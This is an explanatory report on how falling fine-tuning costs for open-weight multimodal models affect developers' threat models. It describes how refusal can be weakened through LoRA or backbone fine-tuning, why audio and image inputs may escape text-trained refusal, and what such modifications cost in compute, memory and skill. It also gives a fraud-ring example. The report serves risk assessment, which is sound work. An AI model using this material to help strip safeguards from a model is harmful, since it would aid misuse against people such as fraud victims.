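# How falling fine-tuning cost changes the threat model for open multimodal models

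## What open multimodal models are and what fine-tuning changes in them

A multimodal language model takes images, sound or both alongside text. Most answer in text, and a few can also speak. Such a model is open-weight when its developer publishes its weights, the billions of trained parameters that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change them. The usual way to change them is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own scans, and a call centre might use recordings of the accents its staff hear. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety behaviour that the developer built in, sometimes without the person doing it intending or noticing this. It has become cheap enough that far more people can do it than a few years ago, which changes what developers have to assume about the people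 who download their models.

### How a spoken question about a photograph becomes an answer

Most multimodal models share one layout. An encoder turns an image or a sound into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts. The language model, called the backbone, processes the converted vectors together with any text and generates the answer. Developers generally train the encoders and the backbone separately and then join them, as Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*.

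Suppose a user photographs a fuse box and asks aloud which switch belongs to the kitchen. One model that can take such a request is Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which has about 31 billion parameters and was released by the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) on 28 April. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), describes how the model processes images and sound. The vision encoder cuts the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels yields 1,024 vectors, and a further step merges every four into one, leaving 256. For audio, the model takes the recording at 16,000 samples a second, measures the strength of each frequency band every 10 milliseconds and compresses the result about eightfold. This produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds, so four seconds of speech become 50 vectors.

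Each encoder has its own projector. After projection, the backbone receives a single sequence of a little over 300 items, plus any text the application adds, and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The same backbone layers process pictures, voices and text, and they would also have to produce the refusal if the question were dangerous.

Models that speak need another stage. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, a backbone called the Thinker writes the text and a smaller model, the Talker, produces the speech. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists 30 billion parameters for the Thinker and 3 billion for the Talker. The two encoders total about 1.2 billion, so the backbone holds most of the parameters a modifier could change.

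Some newer models do without encoders. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says that model has none because separate encoders add delay and take up memory. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the larger Gemma 4 models with encoders use a vision encoder of 550 million parameters, while the 12B model uses a single matrix of 35 million to map each patch of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the backbone's input space. The 12B model uses even less for sound, cutting the raw recording into 40-millisecond slices of 640 samples and projecting each slice directly. Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines Lab, takes much the same approach.

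The encoder's work still has to happen somewhere, and Harwath and colleagues found that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B had in effect become encoders. They fed the model a thousand speech recordings while varying the accompanying picture and text. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the representation of the speech hardly changed (its similarity to a neutral reference stayed well above 0.9, where 1 means identical). It began to vary with the picture and text only after those layers. They also ran text, image and sound separately through the early layers and joined them afterwards. On 1,142 questions that need both the picture and the sound, accuracy held up as well as when the model processed everything together from the start.

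Someone modifying Nemotron 3 Nano Omni can freeze the encoders and train only the backbone. In Gemma 4 12B, the layers that process pixels and the layers that produce refusals are part of the same network, so training aimed at one can disturb the other unless the modifier freezes some layers. This risk is an inference from the design, not a measured effect.

Apertus 1.5, a model from a group of Swiss public institutions, instead uses a tokenizer to convert images and sound into codes from a fixed list, much as it does with words (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The model's vocabulary grew from 131,072 text entries to 266,440, mostly through 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes. The backbone can then train on images with nearly the same software as on text, and at nearly the same speed. Training ran at about 5,470 tokens per second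 on each processor in the first multimodal stage, compared with 5,300 to 5,500 in text-only runs.

### The models now available

The largest models in the table below use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token requires. The figures for Inkling come from *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), published by Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing open models.

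| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Input | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion (41 billion) | text, images, audio | text | Hugging Face |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion (12 billion) | text, images, audio | text | Hugging Face |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30 billion (3 billion), plus the Talker and encoders | text, images, audio, video | text, speech | *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* |
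| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 31 billion (3 billion) | text, images, audio, video | text | NVIDIA |
| Gemma 4 | five sizes, 2.3 to 31 billion | text and images; audio at 2.3, 4.5 and 12 billion | text | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion and 70 billion | text, images, audio | text | Xu and colleagues |

Gemma 4, Qwen3-Omni and Apertus 1.5 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. Apertus's developers publish its training data and code as well as its weights.

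Two later releases mark the ends of the range. On 15 October 2026 Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, under its own licence with limited commercial terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), published twelve days later, presents a family of models of around 2 billion parameters, including one that handles all modalities together, and describes each as small enough to fine-tune on a single graphics processor.

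Larger models still perform considerably better. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested how well models work out what a speaker wants, and Muse Spark Open scored 52.4 overall, compared with 26.9 for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Not every open family stays open, either. *Omni2Web* (2026), a test of building websites from video and speech, lists the newer Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus as closed.

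### Where refusal comes from

A developer builds such a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large dataset, which for Inkling was 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Most of its knowledge and abilities come from this phase, including knowledge that could help someone do harm. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, typically through examples of good answers followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with dangerous requests. Its most visible result is refusal, where the model declines a harmful request although it may well still contain the information requested.

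Safety examples can be a very small part of a multimodal model's training data, and developers may spread them unevenly across modalities. NVIDIA used 30.5 million samples in the first stage that trained Nemotron 3 Nano Omni on all modalities at once. About 14,000 of these were text safety samples and 9,000 were image safety samples, which together make up roughly 0.04% of the tokens. The breakdown of that stage lists no safety set for audio. The next stage added 45,000 safety samples, and later reinforcement learning also covered safety, so these figures understate the total effort.

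Xu and colleagues similarly place their multimodal work on Apertus 1.5 in continued pretraining and the supervised stages, but not in the later preference and charter alignment, which trains the model towards a published statement of principles. Safety testing can also be uneven across input types. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives minimal violations of Google's policies for text and image input at every model size, but no safety results for audio, which three of the five sizes accept.

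Refusal learned mostly from text may therefore carry over only partly to speech and images. This is probably because the backbone learns to refuse when its internal vectors resemble those of the harmful requests in its safety training. A projector tries to place a spoken or photographed request near its written equivalent, but developers first train it on tasks such as captioning and transcription, which reward conveying the content. A request can land close enough for the model to understand it but still fall outside the region where the model learned to refuse. Harwath and colleagues found that speech representations in Gemma 4 12B stay largely separate for the first quarter of the layers, which is consistent with this explanation. However, they tested representations and accuracy, so their results only make the explanation plausible.

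There is also reason to expect some of the refusal behavior learned from text to carry over to images and audio. In Hugging Face's informal trials, Inkling transcribed speech and the words in images before answering. Once the model has written out a request in its reasoning, the request resembles the text it was trained to refuse. NVIDIA produced part of its audio data by converting written user turns into synthetic speech, and developers could do the same with requests the model should decline. Only measurement can show how well refusal holds up in practice, before and after fine-tuning, and the answer differs between images and sound.

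### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The layers of a neural network consist largely of weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in every matrix. For each number, the computer must store a gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, and usually some running averages. Full fine-tuning therefore takes several times as much memory as running the model.

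Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. It leaves the original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The modifier chooses r, called the rank, and usually makes it far smaller than d or k. Many implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which does not change the number of parameters.

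A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. At rank 16, LoRA trains only the matrices B and A, which hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each. Together that is 131,072 numbers, or just under 0.8% of the number in W. At two bytes per number, the LoRA correction takes up about 262 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for W.

This saving limits what fine-tuning can change. BA can alter W's effect in only 16 independent directions, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted update. Teaching a model a large new body of knowledge may therefore need a higher rank or full fine-tuning. Refusal looks easier to change, because developers add it late and with comparatively little data, and because weakening it requires no new knowledge. People who don't intend to weaken refusal also have reason to worry, since a small update made for another purpose can shift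 it too.

B normally starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the model the developer released. When training ends, the modifier can permanently add BA to W, and the result runs like any other copy of the model. The modifier can instead keep A and B as a small separate file, called an adapter, which other people can load onto their own copies.

Anyone fine-tuning a multimodal model also chooses which parts to train. NVIDIA trained only the vision projector in one stage, the audio encoder and its projector in another while the backbone stayed fixed, and everything together in a later stage. Training only a projector changes how images or sounds reach the backbone but not how the model handles written requests. Training the backbone can affect every modality, because all of them pass through it. Fine-tuning on text alone can therefore change how a model responds to speech, and a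 text-only test would miss that change.

Fine-tuning is an intended use of these models. Hugging Face describes Inkling as intended for adaptation through fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab offers a managed fine-tuning tool, and Liquid AI advertises LFM3 as a starting point for specialised models. Developers who release weights have to expect people to make modified copies, mostly for ordinary reasons.

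### Threat models and open weights

A threat model is an explicit account of how a system could lead to harm. It names an actor, their goal, their means and the resulting harm. For example, a fraud ring might want to make thousands of persuasive phone calls to pensioners. Its means are a rented processor, a few hundred dollars and one member who can follow a tutorial, and the harm is the loss of the pensioners' savings. The actor need not be hostile. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on its consultation notes and never tests it again, a patient may get dangerous advice. For open models, a central part of the means is the modification budget, meaning the money, time, skill and data an actor can spend on changing the weights. When fine-tuning gets cheaper, little changes for a state laboratory that could always afford it, but a great deal may change for the fraud ring.

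Who holds the weights determines what a fine-tuning budget can buy. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests over a network. The provider can filter each request and answer, keep logs, close accounts, and quickly correct the model or withdraw it. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets them inspect the training data and test the resulting model before anyone uses it.

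Whoever runs a downloaded copy of the weights controls all of that. Qwen3-Omni's design, for example, leaves room for a safety filter between the Thinker's text and the Talker's voice. A company that serves the model to customers can put one there, but someone who runs the model at home can leave it out. Google tested Gemma 4 without any filters, which is the sensible baseline for a model that many people will run that way. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because its weights would be public. That protection is in the weights, so switching off a filter does not remove it, but fine-tuning also changes the weights.

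A developer also cannot take back a release. The Apertus project has a download gate that makes people accept a use policy and lets the project send them updates, but anyone who has the files can ignore both. Others also make altered copies. The firm Unsloth, for example, has compressed Inkling to about one bit per parameter so that it runs on much smaller machines. If Meta found a serious flaw in Muse Spark Open, it could publish a corrected version and close the download page, but copies already downloaded would still work as before.

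## Estimating the compute and time a modification takes

Anyone with a copy of the weights and a fast enough computer can start retraining the model. An evaluator can estimate the cost of the computer time in advance by counting the tokens in the training data, working out how many arithmetic operations they require, converting the operations into hours on a particular processor, and multiplying by the hourly rent. The estimate is rough, but it can distinguish a one-dollar job from a ten-thousand-dollar one, and threat models seldom need more precision.

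### Counting the tokens

An English word is about one and a third tokens, so a text dataset's token count can be estimated from its word count. For audio, the model's design sets the number of tokens per second, which is 25 for Gemma 4 12B and 12.5 for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. An hour of speech is therefore 90,000 tokens for Gemma and 45,000 for Nemotron. At 150 words a minute, a transcript of the same hour would be about 12,000 tokens, so training on the speech takes roughly four to eight times as much compute as training on the transcript.

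The compute an image requires depends on its resolution. Nemotron turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into 256 tokens, about as many as it uses for 20 seconds of speech. Doubling the width and height quadruples the token count. A modifier can save money by shrinking the images first, but this loses small print and fine detail.

Most fine-tuning runs go through the data more than once, and each pass (called an epoch) adds to the number of tokens processed. Training on a dataset of 3 million tokens for four epochs processes 12 million tokens.

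### From tokens to operations

When a model reads a token, the processor multiplies each active parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. Training then sends the error backwards through the network. The processor works out how the error depends on each layer's input, which takes two more operations per parameter, and how it depends on each weight, which takes another two. Full fine-tuning therefore needs about six operations per parameter per token. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and skips nearly all of the final step, so it needs about four. With N active parameters and D tokens:

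Full fine-tuning: operations ≈ 6 × N × D

LoRA: operations ≈ 4 × N × D

Some laws use the same count of operations as a threshold.

LoRA trains less than 1% of the parameters, but by this formula it saves only a third of the computation, since the error still has to travel back through all the frozen layers. Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026) found a similar saving in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, which timed seven fine-tuning methods on a vision model with 86 million parameters. LoRA trained 0.4% of the parameters, and each epoch took 68% of the operations and 74% of the time of full fine-tuning. Another method, GPS, changed only 0.3% of the weights and saved nothing, because it calculates the changes for every weight and then discards most of them.

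The same reasoning applies to training only the projector of a multimodal model. The projector is tiny, but it comes before the backbone, so the error must pass back through the whole backbone to reach it. Training the projector therefore takes nearly as much computation as LoRA on the backbone.

The formula ignores the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which matter little for short clips but a good deal for long documents or video. It also ignores the encoder. A frozen audio encoder of 600 million parameters, working on twice as many positions as the backbone receives, would add about 9% to the operations for each token of sound in a LoRA run on a 7-billion-parameter model. N should count a parameter once for each time the processor uses it on a token. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from November 2026, runs its middle layers three times for every token. According to Thinking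 Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), it has 3.4 billion active parameters but 5.4 billion weight activations per token. The formula should use the larger number, which raises the estimate by 59%.

### A worked example

Suppose a museum wants a model to recognise the regional accents in its oral history archive. It has 10,000 clips of ten seconds each, about 28 hours of speech, and each clip comes with 100 tokens of text. At 25 tokens a second, a clip is 250 tokens of sound plus 100 of text:

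10,000 × (10 × 25 + 100) = 3.5 million tokens

The museum picks a model with 7 billion parameters, all of them active. One pass of full fine-tuning takes 6 × 7 billion × 3.5 million = 1.47 × 10^17 operations, while LoRA takes 9.8 × 10^16.

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that many firms rent out by the hour, can in principle perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Real jobs run slower because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The share of the maximum speed that a job reaches is called utilisation, and 30% is a reasonable assumption for someone who has not tuned their software. At 30% utilisation, the LoRA run takes five and a half minutes and the full run takes a little over eight.

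*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026. At that price, the LoRA run costs 36 cents and the full run costs 54 cents. If utilisation were only 10%, they would cost $1.08 and $1.62.

### Why real projects cost more

These figures are a lower bound because they cover one pass through the data on a machine that is already running, with software that works the first time.

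The arithmetic itself holds up fairly well. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that LoRA training of an 8-billion-parameter model processes 14 million tokens an hour on an A100, the H100's predecessor, or about 40% of the A100's peak. At Huynh's price of $1.30 an hour, the museum's 3.5 million tokens would take 15 minutes and cost 33 cents. Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out GPUs and has an interest in making them look cheap, but the estimate agrees with the formula.

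Estimates usually go wrong on the number of tokens. Huynh also describes a published tutorial in which someone fine-tuned the text model Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples for four epochs. It took about three hours and $25, including failed runs. At the service's training price of $0.40 per million tokens, $25 buys at most 62.5 million tokens, about 18 times as many as in the museum's single pass. The formula gives about 1.9 hours on an H100 for that many tokens, not far from the reported three.

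Finding good settings can cost much more than the final run. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tried 624 configurations of learning rate and similar settings across three small models before running the main experiments in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, and their results depended heavily on those choices. Few people modifying a model would search so thoroughly, but if the museum did, it would spend about $225 at 36 cents a run.

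In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI agent fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to forecast series such as the weather and the traffic to Wikipedia pages. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that the whole project took 4 hours and 17 minutes and used $426 of a $500 budget. The agent wrote its own tests, compared training methods and abandoned one that made the forecasts worse. The model's errors on new data were about 15% smaller than before fine-tuning.

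An evaluator can allow for all this by multiplying the single-pass estimate by a plausible number of epochs and attempts. With three epochs and ten attempts, the museum's 36 cents becomes about $11. A project with extensive experiments on a small model would probably cost hundreds of dollars.

### Memory decides which machine is needed

The hourly price means little if the training run does not fit in the processor's memory. Full fine-tuning with the usual methods needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages used to update it. For 7 billion parameters that comes to 112 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. The museum's full run would need two H100s for about four minutes each, or software that uses less memory but runs more slowly.

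With LoRA, the frozen weights take two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes of memory, and the adapter adds less than one gigabyte. LoRA reduces memory by far more than the third it saves in computation, so a modifier can use a gaming graphics card such as the RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes. At 30% of its peak, the card would finish the museum's LoRA run in a little over half an hour. Many people already own one, and Sarı gives its median rent as 48 cents an hour, so renting one for the run would cost about 26 cents.

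Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits rather than 16 shrinks them to 3.5 gigabytes. QLoRA, a method from 2023, trains a LoRA adapter on top of these compressed weights. *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte GPU in about 24 hours. At 16 bits, that model's weights alone would have taken 130 gigabytes. QLoRA doesn't reduce the number of operations, because the processor converts the weights back to a higher precision before multiplying them, and the conversion takes some extra time.

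The memory saved by training only a small share of the parameters depends on the size of the model. Training also stores each layer's intermediate results, which take up more memory than the weights in a small network. In Kialy and Ben-Artzi's tests, full fine-tuning of their small vision model peaked at 21.7 gigabytes, whereas two methods that train about 1% of the parameters or less peaked at 23.5 and 29.0 gigabytes. Such methods may therefore not reduce memory much for someone who retrains only a vision encoder of a few hundred million parameters. In a backbone of several billion parameters, the weights take up most of the memory, so LoRA saves a lot.

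The table applies these rules to the museum's 3.5 million tokens. The times are totals across all GPUs, at 30% utilisation, and the costs use Sarı's on-demand price. The memory column leaves out intermediate results, which add several gigabytes or more.

| Model and method | H100 time | Cost | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, full fine-tuning | 8.3 minutes | $0.54 | 112 GB |
| 7 billion, LoRA, 16-bit weights | 5.5 minutes | $0.36 | 15 GB |
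| 7 billion, LoRA, 4-bit weights | 5.5 minutes or more | $0.36 or more | 4 GB |
| Qwen3-Omni's Thinker (3 of 30 billion active), LoRA, 16-bit weights | 2.4 minutes | $0.15 | 60 GB |
| Inkling-Small (12 of 276 billion active), LoRA, 4-bit weights | 9.4 minutes or more | $0.62 or more | 138 GB |
| Inkling (41 of 975 billion active), LoRA, 4-bit weights | 32 minutes or more | $2.11 or more | 490 GB |

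For Inkling, the computation would cost about two dollars, but the modifier has to rent enough memory to hold the model. Hugging Face distributes it in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. The 4-bit weights need at least seven H100s, and the 16-bit weights need 25. Firms usually rent H100s in servers of eight, so at $3.92 an hour per H100, each server costs about $31 an hour. Setting up a model of that size across several processors is also difficult, and the modifier pays rent during the setup.

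### The same job on a metered service

A managed fine-tuning service removes most of that obstacle. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker keeps one copy of each base model in memory for many customers, trains only LoRA adapters and charges by the token.

The directory LLM Reference lists text generated by Inkling on Tinker at $4.68 per million tokens. The price of training can be estimated from the rates for other models on the service. For nearly every sparse model on Huynh's July price list, the training rate is about 88% of the generation rate. At that ratio, training Inkling would cost $4.12 per million tokens, and the museum's job would cost about $14. For the newer Inkling 2 Small, 智东西 gives $1.50 for training and $1.00 for generation, a ratio that would make the job about $25. A single pass over 28 hours of speech, on one of the largest open multimodal models, therefore costs roughly $14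 to $25, provided that Inkling also uses about 25 tokens a second.

Inkling 2 Small takes images but not audio. Training it on 10,000 pictures, with 256 tokens per picture and 100 tokens of accompanying text, would take 3.56 million tokens and cost $5.34. Tinker charges twice as much per token for its version with a longer context window.

For small models, Tinker costs more than renting a GPU. The museum's number of tokens would cost $1.54 on Qwen3-8B at the rates that took effect on 17 July 2026, compared with Huynh's 33 cents on a rented A100. But Tinker doesn't charge for idle time, and Huynh estimates that it is cheaper for anyone who would keep a rented GPU busy less than about 40 to 50% of the time. Most people making an occasional modification would fall below that.

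### Reinforcement learning costs far more

The estimates so far assume supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers that someone has already written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, usually several for each question, and a scoring rule grades them before each update. Writing these answers is slow because the model generates them one token at a time, which leaves the processor partly idle.

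In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve how Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reasons about sounds. The training raised the model's accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, from 68.6% to 76.0%. It needed at least ten A6000 GPUs for three to four days, or 720 to 960 GPU-hours. An A6000 has about a sixth of the H100's peak speed, so at equal utilisation the work would have taken an H100 roughly 110 to 150 hours, about a thousand times as long as the museum's run on a model of the same size. At Sarı's price, those hours would cost $440 to $590.

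Token counts are a poor guide to how long a reinforcement learning run on long tasks will take. 智东西 reports that when Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small this way, half of the attempts took more than eight minutes and the slowest 1% took over four hours. The reported GPU-hours of a similar project are a better starting point for an evaluator's estimate.

This difference matters for threat models because the two methods suit different aims. Changing a model's tone, format or readiness to answer usually takes supervised fine-tuning, which costs a few dollars. Someone who wants the model to perform a difficult task better than any examples they can supply may need reinforcement learning, and should expect to pay hundreds of dollars. A small group or a determined individual can still afford that.

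### Hardware rents fell, then rose again

GPU rent is the easiest part of the cost to follow over time. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred firms that sell or buy GPU time. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that a one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70.

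The price rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand from coding agents, image and video generation and open-weight models, and to a jump in memory-chip prices that made new servers more expensive. In April the price ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, with a midpoint of $2.40.

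Prices appear to have stayed high since then. Sarı's medians for early November 2026 are $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved. These are not directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's figures for negotiated one-year contracts, because they come from public price lists and the reserved median mixes contracts of different lengths. In Sarı's own series, the median on-demand price for a group of eight mainstream GPUs, including the H100, A100 and RTX 4090, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Tinker also raised its training prices by about 10% and its generation prices by about 50% in July 2026, citing the cost of compute.

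Cheaper hardware therefore explains part of the fall in cost between 2023 and late 2025, but none of any fall since. These price changes make little difference to the museum, whose full run would have cost 42 cents at the one-year rate of early 2023, 23 cents at the low point and 33 cents in April 2026.

A shortage of H100s and H200s is a bigger problem for a company training a large model than for a person making a small change to a finished one. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 of these cards in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. A single card for an afternoon is easier to find. In the November catalogues, 57% of the RTX 4090 entries were marked as available, compared with 30% for the H100.

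### What has become cheaper since 2023

Neither LoRA (2021) nor QLoRA (May 2023) is new. Abdulla and colleagues cite a 2023 run that trained an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model in under an hour on eight A100s. Repeating that run today with the same model and data takes the same number of operations, though renting the hardware costs perhaps a fifth less on a one-year contract. If only the rental price had fallen, developers would have little reason to revise their assumptions.

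The larger change is in the models. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, needs fewer operations for its size, but no less memory. In theory, moving from a dense model of 27 billion parameters to a sparse one of 35 billion with 3 billion active cuts the operations by a factor of nine. Tinker's prices suggest a smaller gain. Before the July increase, it charged $3.73 per million training tokens for the dense Qwen3.6-27B and $1.07 for the sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a ratio of 3.5. Huynh says Tinker prices sparse models by their active parameters, but total size evidently counts too, since Qwen3-8B, which is smaller overall but has more than twice as many active parameters, cost only $0.40.

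Low-precision weights make up for some of that. Developers now train models in four-bit formats from the start, so a modifier does not have to compress the weights and risk damaging the model. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights this way, and the model's 26.4 billion parameters take up about 20 gigabytes. The company ran it on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory, but fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model, so this does not show that the laptop could fine-tune it.

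Better small models probably matter most, because they reduce both operations and memory. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes performance comparable to Inkling's from a model with about a quarter of the parameters, and it came out 15 days after Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). By the formula, modifying the smaller model takes 3.4 times fewer operations and 3.5 times less memory. Larger models still do better on harder tasks. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, the company reports 48.2% for Inkling 2 Mini. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small, which uses about three times as many parameters per token and has 22 times as many in total. The company warns that test conditions vary between models, so the gap is approximate.

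A better starting model can also need less training. 智东西 reports that in a reinforcement learning task on company earnings calls, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps to match what Inkling-Small achieved after 200. Each step takes more computation because the newer model has 17 billion active parameters instead of 12 billion. But if the steps process similar numbers of tokens, the newer model reaches the same result with about half the computation.

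Prices for models of similar size have also fallen. In July, Tinker's training rate for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was $6.60 per million tokens. In November, the rate was $1.50 for Inkling 2 Small, which has the same number of active parameters and more total parameters. GPU rental prices cannot explain the difference. More efficient software and low-precision training may account for some of it, and the company may also have set a low price to attract customers to its own model.

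An estimate made for one model goes out of date when a smaller model can do the same work. If a developer calculates that modifying its largest model would cost a hostile group $5,000, that is an upper limit on what the group must spend, because the group may be able to get the capability it wants from a model a quarter of the size. The relevant figure is the cost of modifying the smallest open model that is good enough for the purpose.

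## Estimating the skill and data a modification takes

Cheap computing doesn't help much if someone can't set up a training run or has no data to train on. In 2023, a museum that wanted a model to recognise regional accents would probably have had to hire a machine-learning engineer. Now a fine-tuning service, a published recipe or a coding agent can replace most of that engineer's work, but the museum still needs recordings and someone to label them correctly.

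### What the engineer had to know

Free software for fine-tuning text models already existed in 2023, and a competent programmer could follow a tutorial. Going beyond the tutorial required knowing how to choose between full fine-tuning and LoRA, and how to set the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of epochs. If the model was too large for one GPU, the programmer also had to split it across several and restart the job when one failed.

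The data also had to be in an exact format. A chat model relies on markers that separate the user's turn from its own, and a script that misplaces them trains the model on the wrong text. Audio and images have further requirements, such as the right sampling rate or resolution.

Failed training can be hard to recognise, because a run may finish without an error message and still make the model worse. The training error can fall steadily while the model only memorises its examples. A model that had memorised the museum's clips would perform very well on those clips but poorly on a new voice.

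| Task in 2023 | Who or what can do it now |
|---|---|
| Choosing a method and settings | A recipe's defaults, or a coding agent that tries several |
| Running several GPUs | A managed service |
| Formatting text, images and sound | A recipe, or a script that an agent writes |
| Spotting failed training | An agent in many cases, but the modifier should still check |

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoTrainess* that training language models is still "highly human-intensive", even with capable agents. The agent has to plan each round, build suitable data, keep the job stable, test the saved versions and keep track of all this over many hours.

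### How a managed service divides the work

Tinker manages the GPUs and leaves the training method to the modifier, as *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also describes. The modifier writes a training loop, a short program that can run on an ordinary laptop. The program picks a batch of examples, say 32 questions with their answers, and sends it to the service. Tinker's GPUs run the batch through the base model and the modifier's adapter, measure how far the predictions are from the correct answers, and calculate the gradients. The program then requests an update to the adapter and sends the next batch. It can also send the model test questions during training.

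The person modifying the model still decides what to train on, how to judge the result and when to stop. The Tinker cookbook, a public collection of example programs, covers common cases.

Tinker dropped its waiting list in December 2025. The announcement, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, also introduced image input, with two Qwen3-VL models of 30 and 235 billion parameters. The user's program inserts ordinary image files between pieces of text. Inkling and Inkling-Small, which also take audio, joined the service in July 2026.

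A model trained on Tinker can be used outside the service. When Thinking Machines Lab put Inkling 2 Small on Tinker in November 2026, before releasing its weights, the company said customers could download their own versions once the weights were public. Someone modifying a model for harmful purposes might still avoid Tinker, because the provider can inspect the training data, and would then have to train the model elsewhere.

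### Recipes for models that see and hear

For people who run their own GPUs, the nearest substitute for an engineer is a recipe, which is a training script with a settings file for one particular model. Someone has to maintain the recipe, because the underlying software changes every few months and old scripts stop working.

NVIDIA's *Omni Models* lists the company's recipes for models that combine text with images, audio or video. Phi-4-multimodal came first, in July 2025, followed by Qwen3-Omni in November and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni in May 2026. All of them support full fine-tuning and LoRA. The two Qwen families also have speech-recognition recipes, which load audio datasets directly from Hugging Face. The museum's task is close to speech recognition, so the museum could start from a working example and substitute its own recordings.

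The list also shows the limits of this help. For Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, NVIDIA links to documentation but not to a recipe. The ready-made software package leaves out the component that processes video and images for models such as Qwen3-Omni, so the user has to install it separately. A programmer would solve that in minutes, but a beginner working alone might be unable to continue.

### How well coding agents do the job unaided

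A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them, read the errors and try again. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents train other models. Each agent received a small text model fresh from pretraining, one test to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, but no starter code, training data or settings. There were 28 combinations of four models and seven tests, and the average score gave more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training had gained least.

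In one log, an agent did much of what the museum's engineer would have done. Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 4B to write short programs. It found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test questions and started training on 203,178 examples. The run timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, but the model wouldn't load. It worked out that Gemma 3 needed an extra file for processing images because it is multimodal, and downloaded the file. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score from zero to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent, plus GPU time.

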